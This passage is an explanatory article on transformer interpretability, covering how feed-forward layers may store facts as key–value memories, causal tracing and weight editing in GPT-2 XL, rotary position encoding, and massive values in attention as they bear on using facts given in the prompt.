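# Where transformers keep facts, and what massive activations in self-attention do for facts given in the context

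## What a transformer layer computes and the two kinds of knowledge it uses

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Training sets the network's weights, billions of numbers in the larger models, which then stay fixed while people use it. The model can draw the answer to a factual question from its weights or from the prompt. Asked "What is the capital of France?", it will very likely reply "Paris". The prompt names no city, so the answer has to come from the weights. If a short passage before the question states that the capital of France is London, the model may reply "London", which it can only have got from the passage, or it may still reply "Paris".

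Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, uses "parametric knowledge" to mean what a model learns in training and stores in its weights, or parameters. Contextual knowledge is information the model takes from its context window, which holds the prompt, any documents that other software has added to it, and whatever the model has already written. To test which kind a model uses when the two conflict, researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) starts from a triple the model completes unaided, such as (Paris, capital of, France), states a contradicting one in the prompt, such as (Paris, capital of, Italy), and checks which object the model gives. It puts answers that match neither object, such as "Spain", in a third category because they aren't evidence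 for either source.

This tension matters in practice because a model's weights don't update when facts change. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of men's football. Argentina were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that final holds an outdated answer, which one sentence in the prompt can correct. The same openness to the prompt also lets someone mislead the model by planting a false sentence there.

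The two kinds of knowledge overlap. The answer "Paris" depends partly on the prompt, which contains the word "France", and the answer "London" depends partly on the weights, which hold everything the model has learned about how English sentences work. Researchers also draw the line between the two kinds in different places. The contextual tasks in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) include finding a passkey in meaningless text, judging whether a film review is positive, and solving mathematical word problems. Solving a word problem takes much more than copying a city name, so the range of tasks matters whenever someone reports that an intervention damages "contextual knowledge".

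### One token's path through a layer

The same question can be written as an unfinished sentence, "The capital of France is". For simplicity, we can treat each word as one token. The model then predicts the sixth token from a vector at the fifth position, that of "is". Every position has such a vector, called the hidden state or residual stream. It starts as an embedding that the model looks up for the token "is", which contains no information about France. After the last layer, it has to make "Paris" likely.

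What happens in between is repeated addition. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the arithmetic for the Llama models, whose design has strongly influenced other open models. Each layer has two blocks, attention first and feed-forward second, and each block computes something from the hidden state and adds the result back:

$$h^{(i+1)} = h^{(i)} + F_i\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h^{(i)})\big)$$

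Here $h^{(i)}$ is the hidden state on entry to block $i$, and $F_i$ is an attention block when $i$ is odd and a feed-forward block when $i$ is even. (An attention block also takes in the hidden states at earlier positions.) Llama 2 7B has 32 layers of two blocks each, so its final hidden state is the embedding plus 64 contributions. Each contribution stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it. Researchers can speak of a single component's share in an answer because the contributions are added together.

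The normalization in front of each block rescales the vector:

$$x = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}\;\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

The rescaled vector $x$ has the same direction as $h$ and length $\sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}$, where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the number of channels (entries) in the hidden state. With 4,096 channels the length is 64, so no entry of $x$ can exceed 64, however large the corresponding entry of $h$ is. (Trained models also multiply each channel by a learned scale, which one can fold into the next weight matrix.) The running sum itself is not rescaled between blocks, so its entries can grow.

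An attention block consists of several heads side by side. Each head has three matrices of its own and multiplies the normalized vector at every position by each of them, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position:

$$q_t = W_Q x_t,\qquad k_t = W_K x_t,\qquad v_t = W_V x_t$$

At position $t$ the head takes the dot product of the query with the key of every position up to and including $t$. It turns these scores into weights that add up to one, an operation called softmax, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

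$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\big)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp\!\big(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\big)},\qquad o_t = \sum_{s\le t} a_{t,s}\,v_s$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the restriction to $s \le t$, called the causal mask, keeps out information from later tokens. The exponential turns small differences in score into large differences in weight. Suppose that in some head "France" gets a scaled score 2 higher than each of the other four tokens. It then receives $e^2/(e^2+4)$, or about 65 percent, of the attention from "is". Adding the same amount to all five scores would leave every weight unchanged, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores.

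Another matrix maps the heads' outputs back to the width of the hidden state. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) writes the result as a sum with one term per head, so it makes sense to remove a single head and leave the others in place. Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions, so if the vector at "is" comes to hold information about France, a head moved it there.

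The feed-forward block (MLP) works on each position separately. In Llama-style models it has three matrices:

$$F_{\text{ffn}}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

The up-projection $W_{\text{up}}$ and the gate $W_{\text{gate}}$ each expand the vector to a width $d_{\text{ffn}}$, typically three or four times that of the hidden state. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones close to zero, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two expanded vectors. The down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$ then brings the product back to the original width. Each of the $d_{\text{ffn}}$ intermediate entries is a neuron. Its rows in the gate and up matrices determine which inputs make it large, and its column in the down matrix is the vector it then contributes to the output. This pairing of an input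 pattern with an output vector led to the view that feed-forward layers act as memories.

Older models have a simpler feed-forward block with two matrices and no gate. GPT-J, which is common in this literature, runs its attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel instead of one after the other. In every design, the model converts the last hidden state into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax over these scores gives the probability of "Paris", "London" and every other token.

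In a model whose attention heads together are as wide as the hidden state, the query, key, value and output matrices of one attention block have $4d_{\text{model}}^2$ weights in total. The three feed-forward matrices have between $9d_{\text{model}}^2$ and $12d_{\text{model}}^2$, so roughly 70 to 75 percent of a layer's weights are in its feed-forward block.

### Rotary position encoding

Nothing in the dot product of a query and a key, as written above, depends on how far apart the two tokens stand. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed the remedy that Llama, Gemma and many other models now use, rotary position encoding or RoPE. It splits a query or key vector of $d$ dimensions into $d/2$ pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position $m$:

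$$x'_{2i-1}=r_i\cos(\alpha_i+m\theta_i),\qquad x'_{2i}=r_i\sin(\alpha_i+m\theta_i),\qquad \theta_i = 10000^{-2(i-1)/d}$$

Here $r_i$ is the distance of pair $i$'s point from the origin, $\alpha_i$ is the point's angle before the rotation, and $x'_{2i-1}$ and $x'_{2i}$ are its coordinates afterwards.

When a head multiplies a query rotated for position $m$ with a key rotated for position $n$, the absolute positions drop out and only the distance remains. For one pair, the contribution to the score is

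$$\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_i\rVert\cos\big(\varphi_i + (n-m)\theta_i\big)$$

where $q_i$ and $k_i$ are the two-dimensional pieces of the query and the key and $\varphi_i$ is the angle between them before any rotation. Rotation changes no lengths. The value vectors stay unrotated, and the angles are preset constants that training does not touch.

The pairs turn at very different speeds. The numbers below are for a head of 128 dimensions, which has 64 pairs, and the base of 10,000 that Su and colleagues chose.

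| Pair | Radians per token | Tokens for a full turn | Rotation over 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fastest) | 1 | 6.3 | 652 turns |
| 17 | 0.1 | 63 | 65 turns |
| 33 | 0.01 | 628 | 6.5 turns |
| 49 | 0.001 | 6,283 | 0.65 of a turn |
| 64 (slowest) | 0.000115 | about 54,400 | 0.47 radians, or 27 degrees |

The last row is $10000^{-126/128} \approx 0.000115$, multiplied by 4,096. If a query and a key point the same way in the fastest pair before rotation, that pair's contribution to the attention score falls to 54 percent of its maximum when the tokens are one position apart and to minus 99 percent when they are three apart. Under the same condition, the slowest pair still contributes 89 percent of its maximum at a distance of 4,096 tokens. Of the 64 pairs, 18 do not complete a single turn over that length. The fast pairs therefore suit a head that has to find the previous token, while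 the slow pairs' contributions change little with distance.

Newer models slow the rotation further. *Round and Round We Go!* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) describes how Llama 3 raises the base from 10,000 to 500,000. With 128 dimensions, the slowest pair then turns about 0.01 radians, or half a degree, over 4,096 tokens.

### Probing, knockout, restoration and editing

Most arguments about where a model keeps a fact are based on four methods. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defines a probe as a simple classifier trained to predict a labelled property of the input from the model's internal activations. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses a logistic regression, $P(y=1\mid x)=\sigma(x\cdot w)$, where $x$ is the hidden state or the output of one block, $w$ is the only trained parameter, and $\sigma$ converts $x\cdot w$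 into a probability.

Knockout, or ablation, removes a component and measures what the model loses. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), removing a component can mean replacing its output with zeros, with its average over a dataset, or with its output on another input.

Restoration works in the opposite direction, moving a damaged run back towards a working one. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) describes three passes. The experimenter runs a clean prompt and stores the internal vectors, then runs a corrupted prompt, then runs the corrupted prompt again with one stored vector put back. *PatchLens* (2026) pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in". If a single vector from the first prompt's run shifts the second prompt's answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference.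 Causal tracing repeats this across layers and token positions to map which vectors bring the answer back. Many papers use the broader name activation patching.

Model editing changes selected weights to make the model output a different fact, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. An edit can also unintentionally alter other facts, a side effect that Augenstein calls ripple effects.

### Massive values and massive activations

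Two kinds of outsized number turn up inside these models, and their names are easy to mix up. A massive value belongs to the queries and keys inside an attention head. Jin and colleagues define it over the whole sequence: for head $h$ and dimension $d$ they compute

$$M_{h,d} = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{s} Q_{s,h,d}^2}$$

where $s$ runs over the tokens, and they call the result massive if it exceeds five times the average of $M$ over that head's dimensions. They do the same for the keys.

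A massive activation is a single number in the hidden state of a single token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines it as a value whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state. Massive activations appear at a few tokens and in a few channels.

A made-up example shows how much the definitions of massive values and massive activations differ. Suppose a head with 128 dimensions processes 1,000 tokens, and one key dimension has the value 10 at every token while the other 127 have the value 1. The norm over the sequence is 316 for the first dimension and 32 for each of the others. The average is about 34, so the first dimension's norm is more than nine times the average and counts as a massive value. But no entry in the head is above 10, and a massive activation in the hidden state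 has to be at least 100. If only one token had a large entry in that dimension and the rest had the value 1, that entry would have to be about 160 for the norm to exceed five times the average.

The two are connected, which helps explain why people confuse them. Attention computes its keys from the hidden state, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes massive activations as appearing in the key vectors of their tokens. Researchers have linked massive activations in this way to attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that receive much attention whatever they mean. An extreme entry at one token can therefore affect the keys, but this is different from a dimension that is large across the whole sequence.

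Papers do not use the terms "massive activations" and "massive values" consistently. Sun and colleagues (2024) write that their activations "possess massive values". Jin and colleagues (2025) start by saying that "residual stream activations can exhibit massive values" before they turn to queries and keys, and later call the hidden-state phenomenon "massive attentions". *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Jin and colleagues' work on queries and keys as a finding about massive activations. The conference website gives that paper the subtitle "Understanding Massive Values in Large Language Models", while the paper itself has "Massive Activations". The confusion can't come only from outsiders misreading the work, because Mingjie Sun co-wrote both the 2024 and 2025 papers, and Ruixiang Tang co-wrote both the 2025 and 2026 ones.

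### The two disputes

For the hidden state at "is" to favour "Paris", some weights have to turn a vector that stands for France into one that stands for Paris. The formulas alone don't determine which weights do this. A feed-forward block could make the conversion at the position of "France", and a head could then carry the result to "is". A head could also make the conversion itself, since the vector it carries passes through two matrices on the way. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two competing hypotheses, one that knowledge is stored in the feed-forward layers and one that attention plays the larger part. It also describes work on circuits, in which a fact depends on connections among many components and isn't stored in any one place. Feed-forward blocks contain the larger share of the weights, which makes them a plausible place for facts but doesn't show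 that facts are stored there. Much of the argument is about whether finding a fact in a layer with a probe, restoring it there and overwriting it there with an edit all provide evidence about the same thing.

The second dispute concerns facts from the prompt. Jin and colleagues hold that massive values in queries and keys matter chiefly for contextual knowledge and much less for parametric knowledge. They also trace these values to RoPE, in partial agreement with Barbero and colleagues, who connect the large norms in queries and keys to RoPE's slow-turning pairs. The dispute is over whether the values have a special function in using the context, or are a by-product of position encoding whose removal damages the model generally. The second possibility is plausible because of how a head computes attention scores. Each score is a sum over all the head's dimensions, 128 in the example above,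 and a dimension that is very large in both query and key can supply most of it. Overwriting that dimension can disrupt the head's weights on any prompt, including one that asks only for the capital of France.

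## The view that feed-forward layers store facts as key–value pairs

The case for feed-forward layers starts from the form of their output, a sum with one term per neuron in which each term works like an entry in a lookup table. In the older design, with two matrices and no gate, the sum is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d_{\text{ffn}}} f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here the key $k_i$ is neuron $i$'s row in the first matrix, and the value $v_i$ is its column in the second. When the input $x$ points in the direction of the key, the dot product is large and the block adds a large multiple of the value vector to the hidden state. The function $f$ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the neuron adds nothing when the dot product is negative. Unlike the keys and values of an attention head, these are weights and stay the same for every input.

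The idea is as old as the transformer. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits it to the architecture's original authors.

A block with three neurons is enough to show how a fact could sit in such weights. Suppose the hidden state has four channels. The first is 1 for any country, the second is 1 for France and −1 for Italy, and the last two raise the scores of "Paris" and "Rome". France is then (1, 1, 0, 0) and Italy is (1, −1, 0, 0). (The example leaves out normalization.)

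| Neuron | Key | Value | Coefficient for France | Coefficient for Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, −2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

For France, the block adds three times the first value and one times the third, which gives (0, 0, 3.5, 0.5). Suppose the vocabulary is "Paris", "Rome" and "the", and "the" always scores 0. Before the block, each word has a probability of one third. After it, "Paris" has about 93 percent and "Rome" less than 5. Neuron 1 holds the fact about France, and neuron 3 holds a more general association of countries with capitals.

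If we now overwrite the value of neuron 1 with (0, 0, 0, 1), the answer for France becomes "Rome". The answer for Italy stays the same because neuron 1 is inactive for Italy. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT are based on the same idea. Much of the view's appeal is that it assigns a purpose to the largest block of weights in the model and predicts that someone could change one fact without affecting related ones.

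The example is oversimplified because it contains only a subject, so it would produce "Paris" even if the question were about the language of France. In a real model, either the key must match both the subject and the relation, or the values must add many attributes of France at once and a later component must pick out the right one.

In Llama-style models, which use a gate, a neuron's coefficient is $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)$, where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are its gate and up rows. The layer's output is still a weighted sum of value vectors, but a coefficient can now be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its value. Papers also differ on which of the two vectors is the key. It is $g_i$ in the formulas of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) and $u_i$ in those of *MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal,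 Hannah and colleagues, 2026).

### Reading the keys and values of trained models

Any block of this shape has keys and values in the algebraic sense, even one with random weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) ran the first large experiment to test whether the keys of a trained model respond to anything recognizable. Their model had 16 layers and 247 million parameters and was trained on WikiText-103, which contains more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They sampled ten feed-forward neurons per layer from a total of 65,536. For each of these 160 keys, they computed the coefficient for every prefix of the training sentences ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25.

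The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. A key in layer 1 responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". One in layer 13 responded to text that broke off inside a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Surface patterns like the one in layer 1 dominated layers 1 to 9, while from layer 10 upwards the prefixes more often shared a topic but no particular word. Deleting the last word of a prefix also changed the coefficients less in the upper layers.

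To read the values, the researchers multiplied each value vector by the output embedding matrix, which normally turns the last hidden state into a score for every word. They compared the top-scoring word with the word that followed the key's strongest prefix in the training text. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. In higher layers, the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, far above the 0.0004 percent expected from random guessing, but most neurons still had no match. Some neurons matched very well. For one value in layer 15, the top-scoring word was "each", which was also the next word in 68 percent of its key's top 50 prefixes.

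Two other results suggest that the toy example is too simple. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word for any single neuron in it. Also, "ends in 'substitutes'" is a pattern in text rather than a fact about the world. These experiments showed that feed-forward neurons link such patterns to likely continuations, but concluding that they store facts such as the capital of France takes a further step.

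Part of the problem was the demand that a value predict one exact word. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, dropped it and asked whether the top 30 words of a value vector had a theme. The arithmetic behind this is simple. Adding $m_i v_i$ to the hidden state multiplies the probability of a word $w$, before rescaling, by

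$$\exp\!\big(m_i\; e_w\cdot v_i\big)$$

where $m_i$ is the neuron's coefficient and $e_w$ is the output embedding of the word. In the toy example, neuron 1 multiplies "Paris" by $e^3$, or about 20, and leaves "Rome" alone. Only $m_i$ depends on the input. The product $e_w\cdot v_i$ is a property of the weights, so anyone can list the words a neuron promotes without running the model.

In the WikiText model, annotators could assign 55 percent of the top words to some concept, compared with 23 percent for random vectors of similar size. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the shares were 37 and 16 percent. One GPT-2 value vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers". Geva and colleagues also reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half by raising the coefficients of ten value vectors. So the value vectors affect the output roughly as their top words suggest, at least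 for tone.

### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoder features

Many researchers later switched from reading single neurons to using sparse autoencoders, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. Ye and colleagues pointed out that a feed-forward block already does something very similar, and they tested both on the same benchmark. The table gives some of their scores for a middle layer of two open models. For the explanation score, a language model describes when a feature is active, then uses that description to predict the feature's activity on new text. The probing score is the accuracy of a probe that reads properties such as sentiment from the features.

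| | All neurons | Ten most active neurons only | Sparse autoencoder | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Explanation, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Probing, Gemma 2 2B | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Probing, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Neurons score nearly as well as the autoencoder. But a network with random weights, shown in the last column, isn't far behind either, which weakens the result somewhat. From scores this close together, we learn more about autoencoders, which need extra training and gain little, than about what the neurons store.

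One of the researchers also examined 50 neurons from the Gemma layer without knowing where they came from, and found no clear pattern in 36 of them. The result was similar for the autoencoder's features, with no clear pattern in 35 of 50. The 2020 study reported a pattern in every key, but it used a different model and a different standard, which required a pattern to match at least three of 25 prefixes.

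The part of the benchmark closest to factual knowledge tests attributes of one entity, such as Japan's capital and its continent. It measures how often changing a few features changes the target attribute and how often the other attributes stay the same. The other attributes nearly always stayed the same, but the target attribute changed in only about 1 percent of cases with Gemma's neurons and 0.2 percent with the autoencoder. If single neurons in that layer held such facts the way neuron 1 holds Paris, one would expect the target attribute to change much more often.

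Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject ("The parents are", "The parent is"). They ranked neurons by estimated influence, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values. About 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 at each token position, were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. On questions that lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons that carry out single steps, such as the one from city to state. Manipulating these sets changed the model's answer. Because the step from city to state uses a fact in the ordinary sense, this is better evidence for the feed-forward view than any list of promoted words. It doesn't rule out a role for attention, because the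 attention heads kept working while the neurons were set to their averages.

### Layers trained as lookup tables

In an ordinary transformer, the input to a feed-forward block is a mixture of everything the earlier layers have added, so it is hard to say what question a key answers. Jaiswal and colleagues, who work at Apple, removed the difficulty by changing the architecture. In MemoryLLM, every feed-forward block receives the embedding of the current token, whatever the layer and whatever the context:

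$$X_{L+1}=X_L+\mathrm{Attn}(X_L)+\mathrm{FFN}_L(X_0)$$

Here $X_0$ is the token's embedding and $X_L$ is the hidden state on entry to layer $L$. The output of each feed-forward block now depends only on the token, and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. After training, one can therefore compute every output once and replace the block with a lookup table.

In a version with about a billion parameters, tokens of the same kind, such as punctuation marks, personal names or places, activated similar keys. The researchers multiplied the feed-forward outputs by a factor between 1 and 0.5 to see which abilities declined. At 0.5, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 52 to 32 percent, while accuracy on four reasoning tests fell by much smaller proportions. They concluded that recall depends on feed-forward memory more than reasoning does.

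The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because scores on two of the four reasoning tests could hardly fall. The model began at 52 percent on Winogrande, where guessing gets 50, and at 62 percent on BoolQ, where always answering "yes" gets about 62. The other two tests support the conclusion. The model kept about 65 percent of its above-chance accuracy on HellaSwag and 89 percent on PIQA, compared with 25 percent on ARC-Easy. The largest drop, from 36 to 11 percent, was on LAMBADA, which the researchers count as a recall test. But LAMBADA requires the model to predict the last word of a passage and is designed so that this takes the whole passage, so it tests contextual knowledge at least as much as parametric knowledge.

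MemoryLLM also shows the limits of a pure lookup table. At 737 million parameters, its perplexity on web text (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 22.1, compared with 19.7 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. Most of the gap closed when the researchers returned three eighths of the feed-forward weights to a block that reads the hidden state. One reason for the gap is that the table entry for "Tower" is the same in "Eiffel Tower" and "Tower of London", so it can't contain the city. When a name has more than one token, attention has to combine them before a feed-forward block can look the name up.

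Ordinary feed-forward blocks face a milder form of the same limit, according to Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, a sequel to MemoryLLM. Suppose the hidden states of two tokens are a distance $\delta$ apart, and the block can magnify a difference between inputs at most $L$ times. If the correct outputs are $C$ apart, the error on at least one of the two tokens is no smaller than

$$\frac{C-L\delta}{2}$$

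With $\delta=0.1$, $L=5$ and $C=2$, that is 0.75, regardless of how many neurons the block has. In a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, the hidden states of pairs such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" stayed close together through most of the layers when the rest of the sentence was identical. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because the distances were measured before normalization. When the hidden states are short vectors, normalization lengthens them and increases the difference between them before they reach the block.

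### Building a layer that stores a given set of facts

The most recent work starts from a list of facts and constructs weights that store them, rather than searching a trained model for facts. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, define a fact set as a mapping from keys to values, for example from countries to capitals, with one vector for each key and each value. A block stores the set if, for every key, its output has a larger dot product with the right value vector than with any other value vector. The margin is the difference between the dot product for the right value and that for a wrong one. In the toy example, the margin of "Paris" over "Rome" is 3.

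With $F$ facts and $F$ possible answers there are $F^F$ different fact sets, so telling them apart takes $F\log_2 F$ bits. For a million facts that is about 20 million bits, or 20 per fact. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights has to grow at least as fast as $F\log F$. Giving each fact its own neuron, as in the toy example, is wasteful by comparison, because a model with 4,096 channels then uses 8,192 weights to store those 20 bits.

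Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, reach the $F\log F$ rate with an old idea. A Hebbian memory, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, stores pairs by adding up one matrix per pair, $W=\sum_j v_{f(j)}k_j^{\top}$, where $f(j)$ is the answer that belongs to key $j$. Multiplying it by one of the stored keys gives

$$W k_i = v_{f(i)}\,(k_i\cdot k_i)+\sum_{j\neq i} v_{f(j)}\,(k_j\cdot k_i)$$

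The first term is the right answer. The second is interference from all the other facts, and it grows with the overlap between keys. A feed-forward block can shrink these overlaps before it adds up the stored values. Two matrices $A$ and $G$ are filled with random numbers, and their outputs are multiplied entry by entry, $\phi(x)=Ax\odot Gx$. The dot product of two such vectors is approximately the square of the original overlap. Two random unit vectors with 4,096 channels typically overlap by about 0.016, which squares to about 0.0002. The last matrix of the block is then the Hebbian sum with $\phi(k_j)$ in place of $k_j$, and none of the matrices is trained.

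If the key and value vectors point evenly in all directions, the smallest margin for a block with $m$ neurons and $d$ channels is at least

$$1-C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{m\,d}}$$

for some constant $C$. To keep it above zero, $md$ has to grow in proportion to $F\log F$, and the block's parameter count is proportional to $md$. Doubling a million facts to two million therefore takes about 2.1 times the weights. When the vectors bunch together, as they do in real models, the cost rises by a factor that depends on how crowded they are. An earlier construction by Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, needed $F$ times the twelfth power of $\log F$.

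Trained blocks still need fewer parameters than constructed ones. Dugan and colleagues found that blocks trained by gradient descent, the standard method, stored the same facts with about a twentieth of the parameters their construction needed. Garcia and colleagues reduced the ratio of constructed to trained parameters to between 6 and 10, though with a variant that fits its matrices to the particular facts by least squares instead of drawing them at random. Inside a one-layer transformer, the ratio was at most 3. There, the transformer can use the stored facts only if the margin is comfortably above zero, because attention passes the block an imprecise key mixed with traces of other tokens. When the margin was large enough, the researchers could replace the block to edit facts. In a small model that stored which author wrote which book, they changed a tenth of the facts this way, and the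 model gave the new answers almost without error.

This proves that a feed-forward block can hold about as many facts as any store with that many weights could, and that attention can retrieve them. It is a real gain for the feed-forward view, because a critic can no longer object that such a layer lacks the capacity. It doesn't show that trained language models keep their facts this way. The swap worked because the researchers had put the facts into the block before they trained the rest of the transformer, and they themselves name pretrained models as the next step. The design also differs from the neuron-by-neuron picture that the view began with. Its input weights are random, so practically every neuron responds to every key, and each fact is spread over the whole block. (Whether single "knowledge neurons" exist in trained models is a separate dispute.)

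The paper's title refers to a stronger result, that every feed-forward block is equivalent to a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs after correcting for correlations between neurons. The proof needs only enough varied examples, whatever the block computes, so the result applies equally to a block that adds numbers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) likewise uses the key–value sum to study neurons that do arithmetic. Because the result holds for every block, we can't use it to determine which blocks contain facts.

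The growth rate also can't show that feed-forward layers store facts as key–value pairs. Experiments have found that the number of facts trained transformers memorize rises almost in proportion to their parameters, which fits the constructions well. But the $F\log F$ limit holds for any kind of model, and any efficient store will come close to it. Nichani, Lee and Bietti also treat the weights of attention heads as associative memories.

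## Causal tracing and weight editing as evidence for feed-forward storage

Listing the words that a neuron promotes doesn't show whether the model relies on that neuron when it answers a question. Meng, Bau and colleagues tested what the model relies on by intervening in its computation in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They introduced causal tracing to find which internal vectors matter for a fact, then rewrote a weight matrix at the location they had found. Most of their experiments used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The model is now obsolete, but researchers still use causal tracing and edit facts with descendants of the paper's editing method.

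### Tracing a single prompt

One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". If we again treat each word as one token, the last subject token is "Needle".

The experimenter first runs the model normally (the clean run) and stores the hidden state at every token and layer, along with the probability of "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The words "is in downtown" are intact, but the noise removes most of the information about which building the prompt describes, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.

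The restoration run starts from the same noisy embeddings. At one token and one layer, the experimenter replaces the hidden state with the stored clean one, then lets the model run as usual. Later layers at that token build on the restored vector, and attention heads at later tokens can use it, while the other subject tokens stay corrupted. Covering every token and layer takes 6 × 48 = 288 runs for this prompt.

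Writing $P$ for the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean run and $P_*$ for its probability in the corrupted run, the total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of one hidden state $h$ are

$$\mathrm{TE}=P(o)-P_*(o),\qquad \mathrm{IE}(h)=P_{*,\,\text{clean }h}(o)-P_*(o)$$

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 60 percent in the clean run and 5 percent in the corrupted run, and restoring the vector at "Needle" in layer 15 raises it to 35 percent. The total effect is then 55 percentage points, and the indirect effect of that vector is 30. Restoring the last hidden state at "downtown" would always recover all 55 points, because the model computes its answer from that vector. The experimenter is looking for earlier vectors that also recover a large share.

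### Effect sizes in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten noise samples for each. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27 percent to about 8.5 percent, a total effect of nearly 19 points. Restoring a single hidden state, at the last subject token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. They had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, but the effect at this site, several tokens before the answer, was a discovery.

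The researchers next restored feed-forward and attention outputs separately. Restoring the output of one block had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once, about a fifth of the model.

| What they restored | At which token | Layers | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 points |
| Ten feed-forward outputs | Last subject token | around 17 | 6.6 points |
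| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | strongest window | 1.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt | around 32 | 8.0 points |

At the last subject token, the feed-forward outputs recovered about four times as much as the attention outputs. At the end of the prompt, attention dominated, and its effect was larger than that of the feed-forward layers at the subject. Meng and colleagues interpret this late effect as heads at "downtown" copying the fact that the feed-forward layers at "Needle" supply. The trace doesn't establish this, since it would look much the same if the heads also helped select the answer.

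The pattern held when the researchers used a different kind of Gaussian noise or also corrupted the token after the subject. It did not hold for every fact: for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric", and for the maker of Windows Media Player it was "Windows".

### The severing test

A large indirect effect for the hidden state at "Needle" has two possible explanations. The vector may already contain something about Seattle, or it may only identify the Space Needle, in which case later layers still have to look up the city. Restoring the vector would bring back the answer either way.

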